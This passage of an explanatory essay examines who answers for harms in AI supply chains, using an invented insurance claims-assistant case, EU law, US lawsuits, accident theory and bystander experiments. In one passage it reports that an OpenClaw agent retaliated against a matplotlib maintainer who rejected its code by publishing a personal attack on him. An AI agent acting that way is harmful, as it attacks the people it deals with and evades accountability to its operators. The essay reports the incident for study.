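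The lab might still test to protect its reputation, and a big customer could negotiate better terms. Regulators can help smaller customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires certain firms that outsource IT services to ensure that their suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and open their data and premises to inspection. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, this encouraged suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The rule puts the duty on customers, so they have good reason to refuse contracts without those terms, and suppliers that want their business must agree. A similar rule for AI might well have got the insurer a better release note.

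Britain can also regulate important suppliers directly. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess its own resilience every year and take part in tests of how it would handle incidents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, from July 2026, predicted that the Treasury would designate major AI providers by the end of the year. But the regime is aimed at disruption of the whole financial system, so it is unlikely to cover 400 wrong refusals at one insurer.

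### The EU AI Act's duties along the chain

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It defines the "provider" of such a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If the claims assistant were high-risk, the insurer could therefore be its provider without having written any of the code. The insurer would also be its deployer.

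Article 25 treats a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). The duty thus falls on the firm that made the decisive change, which is often the firm best placed to check its effects.

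In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and strengthened Article 25 in several ways. When a new provider takes over a system in one of these cases, the original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which it can do in its terms at almost no cost.

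The amended Article 25 requires suppliers of parts and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The list of suppliers now expressly includes those that supply an AI model. Volunteers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but companies that publish general-purpose models (models suited to many tasks) under such a licence are not. The European Union's amendments also make breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

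These rules might have helped the owner of the join between the connector and the model, who needed to know when either had changed. But their effect depends largely on the parties' written agreement, because the Act leaves them to specify what is "necessary", and a dominant lab may draft that clause itself. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

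None of this applies yet. Most high-risk duties, including Article 25, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that firms are supposed to follow.

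The claims assistant may never come under these rules. The Act's high-risk list covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not mention claims handling, so an assistant that refuses claims for damaged roofs is probably outside it.

The duties of general-purpose model providers are already in force. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A provider must document how it trained and tested its model and tell firms that build on it about the model's capabilities and limits. But this information is generic. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a developer must document known biases in its training data but need not predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in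 London. The lab could probably comply in full without documenting how its model reads a date such as 03/11.

The same paper warns that detailed process rules could turn compliance into ticking boxes, because a regulator can easily check whether a test took place but less easily whether it was useful. In the claims case, every team had run a test and all the tests had passed.

### Product liability and the money that nobody owes

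Fines under the AI Act do not go to the people harmed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write the rules into national law. The new definition of "product" includes software, according to a European Parliament summary. The German government's bill, published by the Bundestag, confirms that makers of AI systems are covered and notes that manufacturers often keep control of a product after selling it.

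An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* includes the makers of components and the providers of related services among the directive's "economic operators". If a defective model makes a finished product defective, the makers of both can therefore be liable. A contract cannot take away the injured person's rights.

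When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any one of them. That firm can then seek contributions from the others. This largely spares the victim from the problem of many hands, but it is not designed to identify the firm that could have prevented the damage at the lowest cost, and what each firm finally pays depends on what the firms can recover from each other. The *EU product liability directive 101 chart* notes that a manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover from a very small or small company that supplied a software component. Such an agreement may help a start-up survive, but it weakens the start-up's financial incentive to prevent defects.

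heise online's *Update for liability law* reports that the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The volunteers who wrote the claims assistant's framework would therefore not be liable under the directive. A company that builds the framework into a commercial product can still be liable for a defect the framework causes. This fits Calabresi's rule quite well, because the company, unlike the volunteers, can test the framework in its product.

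None of this applies to the 400 customers, because the directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA likewise writes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. Much of what composite AI systems do in offices, from refusing claims to paying invoices, can cause only purely financial loss.

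The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have helped with some of those losses. It covered fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output unless the firm showed otherwise. Claimants would then have had less need to work out what happened inside a supply chain. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

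On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal of AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted the rules back and thought AI firms should pay for harm like other manufacturers. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would naturally hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

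The charger is a good comparison for a fault that a supplier builds in, but a poor one for the date error, which no single part contained. Kokalari's answer doesn't address that error either. The AI Act requires some firms to take precautions, but a customer whose claim arrives months late still has to find a legal ground for compensation elsewhere.

### American cases against suppliers

US courts are working out how to divide responsibility between suppliers and deployers case by case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday for discrimination over its software, which screens candidates for many employers. Workday was not the employer and argued that the employment laws in question did not cover it. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed, as Blycha and colleagues note. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary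 approval for other applicants to join an age discrimination claim. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

Under the agency theory, a supplier would be liable because employers had delegated part of their own job, rejecting candidates, to it. Calabresi's reasoning partly supports this, because Workday can test its software once for all its customers, while each employer sees only its own applicants. But an employer chooses the criteria and can reconsider the people it turned down, so the supplier's liability would be a poor reason to excuse the employer.

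*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a supplier further back in the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. She also sued Google, which she said had supplied technology behind the app. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and let her pursue claims against Google as a component maker. Her complaint alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, a larger role than selling a general-purpose part to a stranger. In January 2026 the parties reported that they had agreed to settle, so her case is unlikely to produce a final ruling on whether Google was liable as a component maker.

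If other courts follow the same reasoning, a model provider that helps a customer integrate its model may face more liability than one that only sells access. Providers might then avoid getting involved in customers' products, even though working closely with customers is one of the better ways to find faults where the model and the product connect.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, and that it misled people about its safety. The suit, which is at an early stage, could establish what precautions a model provider owes to outsiders. It is a weaker test of how to divide a duty between firms, because OpenAI both built and tested the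 models in question and so cannot easily argue that a separate deployer was better placed to stop them.

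## The view that responsibility depends on relations between teams

Naming owners and assigning liability both start from a list of components or firms. Critics argue that such lists miss harms that arise from interactions between the parts. The date error in the claims case arose this way, after every team's own tests had passed. *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies disaster research to AI, argues that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a model's good test results cannot establish that a product built on it is safe. The paper adds that many attempts to improve the components push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users.

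A supporter of named ownership can argue that the joins between components should have owners too, but five components form ten possible pairs and 20 form 190. Some faults also need three conditions at once. The date error needed an ambiguous format, a new way of reading it and a rule that refused claims automatically. The owner of a join also depends on the teams on either side to report changes. On the relational view, how those teams deal with each other matters at least as much as who the named owner is.

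### Suchman's located accountability

The best-known statement of this view is *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002) by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who had worked for 20 years in a multinational technology company. Suchman criticises two common attitudes among designers. In "design from nowhere", they treat a product as a finished object for users they will never meet, and lose sight of their own part in what happens to it. In "detached intimacy", they are deeply involved with their profession and employer but cut off from the places where people use the technology, and leave questions of responsibility to the employer.

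Under located accountability, people answer for technology from their own place in a network of working relations. Nobody sees or controls the whole network, and Suchman thinks developers should stop imagining that they could. But she doesn't accept limited knowledge as an excuse. In her view, seeing the world from a particular place is what makes people responsible for what they see and build.

In practice, this means fewer hand-offs and more learning across boundaries. Suchman describes a project at a large law firm, where lawyers told her team that labelling documents for a database was mindless work, suitable for automation or outsourcing. The researchers watched the people who did the labelling and found that it required interpretation and judgement. They designed a prototype that would automate some of the tedious steps but leave the workers in control. A design based only on what the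 lawyers said would probably have automated the wrong things. The project ended with the prototype, so it shows how engineers can learn what a specification leaves out, but not whether the resulting product works better.

In the claims case, an afternoon with the insurer's claims staff might have led the connector company's engineers to choose a clearer date format.

### Three proposals from Widder and Nafus

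Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, apply Suchman's idea to AI. They focus on modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also leads engineers to treat whatever lies outside their module as someone else's responsibility, an attitude they often encountered in interviews. They describe three possible responses, which differ in how much modularity they keep.

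**Working within modules** keeps the existing division of work between teams. A model card, a document that describes a model's uses, test results and limits, would accompany the model, and each team would add what it had learned. A manager would decide which parts engineers fill in and which belong to sales, legal or user research staff. In the claims case, the consultancy could have added a line saying that the assistant relied on the model to read dates with the day first. This approach is easy to introduce because it barely changes anyone's job. But as Widder and Nafus acknowledge, worries people voice only in private still have no route into official discussion, and harms that don't fit into any module are left to policymakers.

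Strengthening the interfaces keeps the modules but adds obligations between the people who make them. Customers would routinely ask suppliers hard questions, as buyers of physical goods often do, and contracts would require suppliers to answer. The insurer would tell the lab what it used dates for, and the lab would tell the insurer what it had changed.

Widder and Nafus also want engineers to consider what their product makes easier or harder, not only whether they have full control. One team they interviewed had removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is it?). Anyone could still train a recognition model with more work, so this approach does not fully prevent misuse. The proposal also gives harmed people no built-in way to be heard, and some firms may be reluctant to share bad news. Widder and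 Nafus cite a study in which AI entrepreneurs had to hide their ethics work from investors who did not want them to admit limitations.

Rejecting modularity would mean shortening the supply chain as far as possible and building software with the people it affects. One example is a patient intake form that the researcher Gray and her team created with community health workers in North Carolina, as part of work on fair access to vaccines for Black and Latinx communities. It took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones. An insurer taking this approach would involve customers and claims staff in the design, and might decide not to automate refusals at all. The process is slow and uncertain, and investors may object that it does not scale. It also does not settle how to handle general-purpose components, since the insurer would probably still need somebody else's model.

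Widder and Nafus describe these measures as hypothetical interventions and did not test them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* notes that other researchers have seldom studied whole supply chains. There is therefore still little evidence on whether better relations between firms prevent harm.

### Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson presents an engineering version of the relational view in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The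 computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although no component had failed.

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within constraints. In the reactor, for example, water had to be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst entered. Accidents occur when no person or mechanism adequately enforces such a constraint. The model covers organisations as well as machines, from plant operators and managers up to regulators and legislators. Each level imposes constraints on the one below through rules, resources and instructions, and needs feedback to learn whether those constraints are working.

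Leveson takes from systems theory four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a person, an organisation or a machine:

1. It has a goal.
2. It can affect the system.
3. It has a model of the system, meaning some representation of how the system works and what state it is in.
4. It can find out the system's actual state.

A thermostat meets all four conditions because it has a target temperature, a switch for the heating, a simple rule about when to use it and a thermometer. The insurer's software manager met only the first two. The manager wanted the assistant to refuse only invalid claims and could have sent refusals to a human reviewer. But the manager still assumed that the model read dates as before, and the weekly refusal rate did not reveal the change. Naming the manager as owner would have clarified the goal and perhaps added authority, but would not by itself have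 supplied the missing information.

The other firms had control loops too, and each lacked some feedback:

| Controller | What it should prevent | How it could act | Feedback it had | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Updates that break customers' products | Change or delay the update | Average benchmark scores | Results on customers' own tasks |
| Connector company | Fields that mislead the next program | Change or document the date format | Comparison of dates with the forms | How the model read the dates |
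| Consultancy | Faults between the parts | Change the instructions to the model, until handover | A full test with the earlier model | A test with the updated model |
| Insurer | Refusals of valid claims | Send refusals to a person | Weekly refusal rate and, later, complaints | Whether individual refusals were right |

Two channels between the firms were also missing. The lab's release note went down the chain, but no results came back up, and after the consultancy left, nobody took over its feedback loop. Complaints eventually reached the insurer, but too late to prevent 400 refusals.

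Checking a sample of refusals would have repaired the insurer's own loop. If the fault made one refusal in ten wrong (an invented figure), the errors would be too few to stand out from the normal variation in the weekly rate. But a reviewer who checked 30 random refusals in the first week would have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of seeing at least one wrong refusal. The reviewer might still not recognise the error or report it, especially in a company that punishes people for bad news.

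Leveson borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" from the French researcher Jacques Leplat for a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in others. The lab changed its model while the consultancy's instructions and the insurer's checks stayed the same. Leplat also thought accidents were most likely in boundary areas, where it is unclear who is in control, and in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same thing. At an iron and steel plant he studied, the transport and furnace departments each waited for the other to fix a signal meant to show transport workers the state of the blast furnace, so it stayed broken.

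Another researcher, Faverge, suggested that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. Two departments in one company share a manager at some level, but the lab and the insurer have none in common. The closest substitute would be a regulator with powers over both.

Engineers can use the same ideas before an accident. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they draw the control loops, ask how each control action could become unsafe, and trace the possible causes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that this can reveal where feedback from monitoring or outside scrutiny is missing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that applying STPA to an AI system identified causes that less structured analysis may miss.

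Leveson's evidence comes from a few past accidents, including a friendly-fire shootdown and a contaminated water supply. She found that STAMP gave a more complete account of their causes than the official reports. But her team developed the method, applied it themselves, and already knew how each accident had ended. A longer list of causes may help engineers, but it does not show that organisations using the method have fewer accidents. Leveson also expects STAMP to be of little use in lawsuits, because it does not assign blame to a particular person or group.

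### When no one can be held accountable

*No One to Blame* argues that in some arrangements of people, organisations and AI systems, nobody is able to take the role of the accountable party, so accountability is impossible "regardless of effort" until the arrangement changes. The researchers call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They compare being accountable to being a company director, a position nobody can hold through expertise alone because an institution's rules must create it. Widder, Nafus and Leveson, by contrast, all assume that better relations or controls could solve much of the problem.

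To find the conditions that produce such arrangements, they searched the Scopus database in March 2026 and found 472 publications. After screening these and following citations, they kept 15 papers. They then re-analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them from technical backgrounds, seven from law and seven from sociotechnical fields such as responsible AI. The interviews came from another project, so the questions were not designed for this purpose. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often independent coders agreed.

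The researchers identified 20 themes in nine categories. Two themes came only from the interviews: practitioners' lack of contact with the standards that apply to them, and their flat assertion that an AI system cannot be punished. The researchers turned each theme into a question and applied all 20 questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

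| Category | Themes, in plain terms | Found in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Accountability spreads within organisations, between organisations, and through growing chains of models and agents; powerful firms escape it | 4 of 4 |
| Sanction incapacity | An AI system is not a legal person or a natural person; people simply assert that it cannot be punished | 3 of 3 |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear; practitioners don't know or use the standards | 2 of 2 |
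| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision or person | 2 of 2 |
| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand or experience consequences | 1 of 1 |
| Temporal rationalization | AI acts faster than people can supervise; oversight decays over time | 2 of 2 |
| Accountability displacement | Firms deflect blame; people defer to AI or treat it as human; the person in charge lacks authority | 3 of 4 |
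| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 0 of 1 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit or speed comes before accountability | 0 of 1 |

The study also identified eight links through which some categories reinforce others. For instance, when accountability spreads across several firms, each boundary between them hides information, making outcomes harder to trace, and gives each firm another party to blame.

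OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents, has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaims liability. Its supply chain includes the framework's developers, model providers, plugin authors, platforms and the people who operate the agents. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog.

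The score of 17 out of 20 is less informative than it looks. No AI system is a natural person, can experience punishment, or can currently be sued, so practically every AI product meets three of the conditions. The claims assistant would meet them too, even though the insurer clearly answers to its regulator. The researchers used only three public sources on OpenClaw and acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may have raised the score. They did not score a more tightly governed system for comparison. In the matplotlib incident, the most obvious obstacle was that nobody knew who ran the agent, which a registration scheme might have fixed.

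"Regardless of effort" may therefore describe only present arrangements. The researchers partly accept this. They mean that no effort can succeed while a configuration persists, and they say that what varies is whether it can change and how deeply. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because any successful effort can count as a change of configuration. Their appendix is more useful, since it sorts the 20 themes by what it would take to overcome them:

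- Three are "practically achievable" with existing measures. One is the spread of accountability within an organisation, which the researchers would address through clear allocation of responsibility and better tracking. Another is formal responsibility without authority.
- Ten are "theoretically achievable", but only through new arrangements such as different liability rules. They include the spread of accountability between organisations.
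- Three are "conceptually unachievable", and all three concern the AI system itself as the accountable party. The researchers' answer is to put liability on humans regardless of fault, or to restrict the system's use.
- The other four fall into two groups at once, depending on the situation.

The appendix supports having named owners inside a firm and contradicts the idea that supply chains cannot be fixed. None of the three themes classed as conceptually unachievable prevents a court from holding a company accountable. The most relevant finding for the claims assistant is that the four firms are unlikely to solve the problem by trying harder under their existing contracts.

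### Whether shared relations bring diffusion back

Suppose that after the refusals, the four firms start a monthly call and a shared channel for reporting changes. More engineers now know how the date field affects customers. But more of them can also assume, as before, that someone else on the call will re-run the old claims.

Leveson's examples give some reason for concern about overlapping duties. A Milstar satellite was lost after its launch rocket used faulty data from a software load tape. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone assumed that someone else was doing so. In the steel industry, Leplat found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where people worked on the same thing, although these were only a small percentage of all areas of activity. This figure does not prove that sharing work caused the incidents,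 since shared work might simply be more dangerous.

Suchman anticipates part of this objection, accepting that in a real sense no one person is responsible for the outcome of collective labour, and that people can use this as an excuse. She answers that each person remains responsible for their own participation. Like Rickover's claim that sharing a responsibility does not reduce anyone's portion, this describes what people owe, and an engineer may agree with it and still wait for a colleague to act. Widder and Nafus offer more enforceable arrangements, namely contracts between firms and a manager who decides who completes each part of a model card. Leveson's model likewise requires an identifiable controller for every constraint. In these versions, the relational view still depends on named ownership.

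Accident research also gives a reason to keep some modularity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of American air traffic control to deliberate separation. Controllers divide the airspace into non-interacting sectors, limit and control the handover of aircraft between them, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. More contact between everyone would not obviously make the system safer. Widder and Nafus's second proposal, stronger interfaces, fits this example much better than their third.

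AI components are harder to separate than sectors of airspace because one update can change how a model handles every kind of input. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that an analysis of AI supply chains as networks found that the chains are not modular, since upstream choices such as fairness constraints affect later products in complex ways.

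Some separation is still possible. The connector company could send day, month and year as separate labelled fields, and the consultancy could compare the dates in ordinary code, so that model updates could no longer change the result. For tasks that need the model, the insurer would still need a named owner to re-run the old claims after each update, and a way to send the failures back to the lab.

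## Do people do less when others could act?

The case for naming owners and the worry about shared channels and monthly calls both depend on the assumption that an engineer who can leave a task to eleven colleagues often will. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption on students in laboratories, and criminologists have observed passers-by on city streets.

### The seizure experiment

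In 1964 an attacker killed Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched from their homes without calling the police. Researchers have since questioned that account, but commentators at the time blamed the witnesses' inaction on apathy or city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation, and staged an emergency to test this.

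Students from New York University each sat alone in a small room and discussed the problems of college life through headphones and a microphone. The experimenter said he would not be listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, for about two minutes, so nobody could find out what the other listeners were doing. The other voices each student heard were recordings. One belonged to a young man who mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. The recording stopped after 125 seconds, and the researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room, up to six minutes.

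Some students believed that they alone could hear him. Others believed that one or four more people were listening.

| Other listeners | Students | Reported the seizure before the recording stopped | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the participants who thought they were the only listener reported the seizure within six minutes, compared with only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Participants who had not reported it after three minutes never did.

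The students who stayed put did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the young man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still deciding what to do. Measures of alienation, authoritarianism and social responsibility did not predict how fast the students reacted.

It also made no detectable difference whether the other listener was a man, a woman or a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard the premedical student reported the seizure, rather than leaving it to someone with more experience. But five is a very small group, and they only had to fetch someone, which takes no medical skill. Engineers may defer more to a colleague who knows the system when the task requires skill, such as re-running an insurer's old claims.

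The comparison between the groups indicates that the presence of other listeners affected what students did, although those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but not influenced by them. An engineer could be just as sincerely mistaken about the influence of her colleagues, so interviews alone are a poor way to detect this effect.

Darley and Latané measured what people did and only inferred what they felt. They attributed the difference between the groups to "diffusion of responsibility", but the experiment did not rule out other explanations.

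### Whether five listeners are safer than one

The young man would have cared less about any one listener than about whether somebody came. Darley and Latané give a formula for this. If each of *n* listeners has a chance *P* of helping by a certain time, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *P*)ⁿ is the chance that all of them fail to help. *P* has to be the figure for people who believe that *n* listeners are present, because it changes with the size of the group. For the moment when the recording stopped, the formula gives:

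| Listeners | Chance that each helps | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 85% |
| Two | 62% | 1 − 0.38² = 86% |
| Five | 31% | 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% |

Help was about as likely to come from five people together as from one person alone. If each of the five had been as ready to help as a lone listener, the chance of nobody helping would have been below one in 10,000.

Help from a group of five would also have come later. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, there was about a 50% chance that a lone listener had gone for help, but Darley and Latané calculated no chance that anyone in a group of five would have. After the first minute, the chance of help was high for every group size.

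These figures are rough because the 31 per cent stands for only four of 13 students. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 58 per cent, which would put the chance of help from five listeners between 49 and 99 per cent. The experiment gives good evidence that each person did less when others could also help, but it can't show whether a victim was more or less likely to get help from a group than from one person.

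The same arithmetic applies to the twelve people who could read the lab's release note. Suppose a sole reader would have an 85 per cent chance of re-running the claims test. The chance that at least one of twelve readers re-runs it would be the same if each had a 15 per cent chance of doing so. Above 15 per cent, telling all twelve makes a re-run more likely than telling only one, even if each is much less reliable than a sole reader would be.

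This assumes that the listeners decide independently. That was reasonable in the seizure experiment, where nobody could hear anybody else, but engineers on one project share deadlines, managers and misunderstandings. If all twelve are too busy in half the weeks of the year, and each has a 30 per cent chance of running the test in any other week, each person's average chance is still 15 per cent. But the average chance that anyone runs it falls from 86 per cent to 49 per cent. Backup safety devices have the same weakness when a single fault can disable all of them.

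### Bystanders in later experiments and on the street

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 separate results from studies dating from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help when alone, a drop of this size would leave about 36 per cent willing to help in company. By Darley and Latané's formula, the victim would still have a better chance of being helped with two such people present (59 per cent) than with one person alone (50 per cent). The seizure experiment, the most famous in the field, found a far larger drop than average, from 85 to 31 per cent, or about 1.5 standard deviations on the same scale.

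The effect also varied a lot around the average. It was weaker when the situation looked dangerous or an attacker was present. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated and so help more. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when the other people present were ordinary participants. It was stronger when the others were actors who did nothing or were present only virtually, as most engineers are in a shared channel.

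Victims of street conflicts usually get help. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, for instance by calming or holding back an aggressor or looking after a victim. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1, and ten more by about 2.6. The rate of intervention did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe than people in the other two.

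This does not contradict the seizure experiment. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom nearly four intervened, so most people did nothing even when the victim got help. Philpot and colleagues state that their study examined whether anyone intervened in a conflict, not whether each person was less likely to help when others were present. They also counted everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, including any friends of the opponents, who may have had stronger reasons to step in.

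The street study gives companies reason not to assume that a large audience always means inaction. But a street fight is loud, plainly wrong and visible to everyone at once, and bystanders can see whether anyone else has stepped in, while none of this is true of a release note about improved accuracy.

### Not feeling responsible and not being pivotal

Darley and Latané give three reasons why a witness might hold back when others are present. The pressure to help no longer falls on one person, several people would share any later blame, and somebody else may already have gone for help.

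A person feels less obliged to act when others share the pressure and the blame. Believing that help is already on its way affects her differently, by making her think she is not pivotal, meaning that her own choice will not decide the outcome.

Among the twelve readers of the release note, one engineer might know that nobody will re-run the claims test unless she does it, but not feel responsible because she considers it the insurer's job. A colleague might feel strongly responsible for the assistant but assume that the connector company has already tested the new model. He would run the test as soon as he learned that nobody had.

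A screen showing that the test is overdue would probably be enough to get him to act. It might not change what she does, since she already knows, and she would be more likely to act if she were made the test's owner. But even an owner who feels responsible can correctly conclude that effort is pointless, as when the lab will withdraw an old model whatever its customers say.

The seizure experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right, because adding listeners changed both the students' share of the responsibility and the likelihood that somebody else had already acted. Economists have since designed an experiment in which people state how likely they think it is that their own action will decide the outcome.

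### When one person is enough to cause the harm

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy young mouse. Those who refused got nothing, and their mouse lived. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who agreed received €10, and if even one member agreed, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

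Among people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. Every group had at least one member who took it, so all the mice in the group condition died. The rise is modest and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the design discouraged group members from taking the money, since one who turned out to be pivotal would be responsible for eight deaths instead of one.

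Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a short calculation. Count the benefit of €10 as 1, let *c* be how bad a person would feel about the deaths, and let *q* be the chance that she is pivotal, which here means that all seven others refuse. If she takes the money, she gets 1 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *q*, so she can expect −(1 − *q*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good when

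1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *q*)*c*, or *qc* ≤ 1

A person deciding alone is certain to be pivotal (*q* = 1) and takes the money only if *c* is no more than 1. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of being pivotal takes it even if *c* is as high as 10. The effect reinforces itself, because people who expect others to take the money have more reason to take it too.

People's stated beliefs fit this account. Group members who thought it likely that everyone else had refused were much less willing to take the money. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 17 members guessed that nobody else had taken the money, and only one of those 17 had taken it. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so part of the link between belief and choice may exist because people who would refuse expect others to refuse too.

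About 18 per cent of people who saw no chance of being pivotal still turned the money down. They may have thought taking it was wrong whatever the others did, though a few may have made a mistake.

Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, but many people in Bonn acted as though it were valid.

### Decisions in sequence

A second experiment replaced the mice with a gift to a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone chose between keeping €10 and donating €15. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if all eight gave up their €10, and nothing if anyone kept it. Some groups decided all at once. In others, members decided one after another, and each knew how many people before them had kept the money. The groups then played a surprise second round, after learning whether anyone had kept the money in the first.

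| Condition | Kept the money, first round | Kept the money, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Eight at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Eight in sequence, all members | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Eight in sequence, first member only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

Of these experiments, the one in which group members decided in sequence is the most like a supply chain, where each team usually knows something about what earlier teams have done. Once one member had kept the money, 94.8 per cent of those who followed did the same. While the donation was still intact, only 32.2 per cent kept the money, slightly fewer than among people deciding alone. Falk and Szech suggest that people who saw a run of generous choices inferred both that their own choice might decide the outcome and that the group expected generosity.

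The high overall figure for the sequence therefore comes mostly from people who could no longer save the donation. It is not evidence that deciding in sequence makes people more selfish than deciding at the same time, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17).

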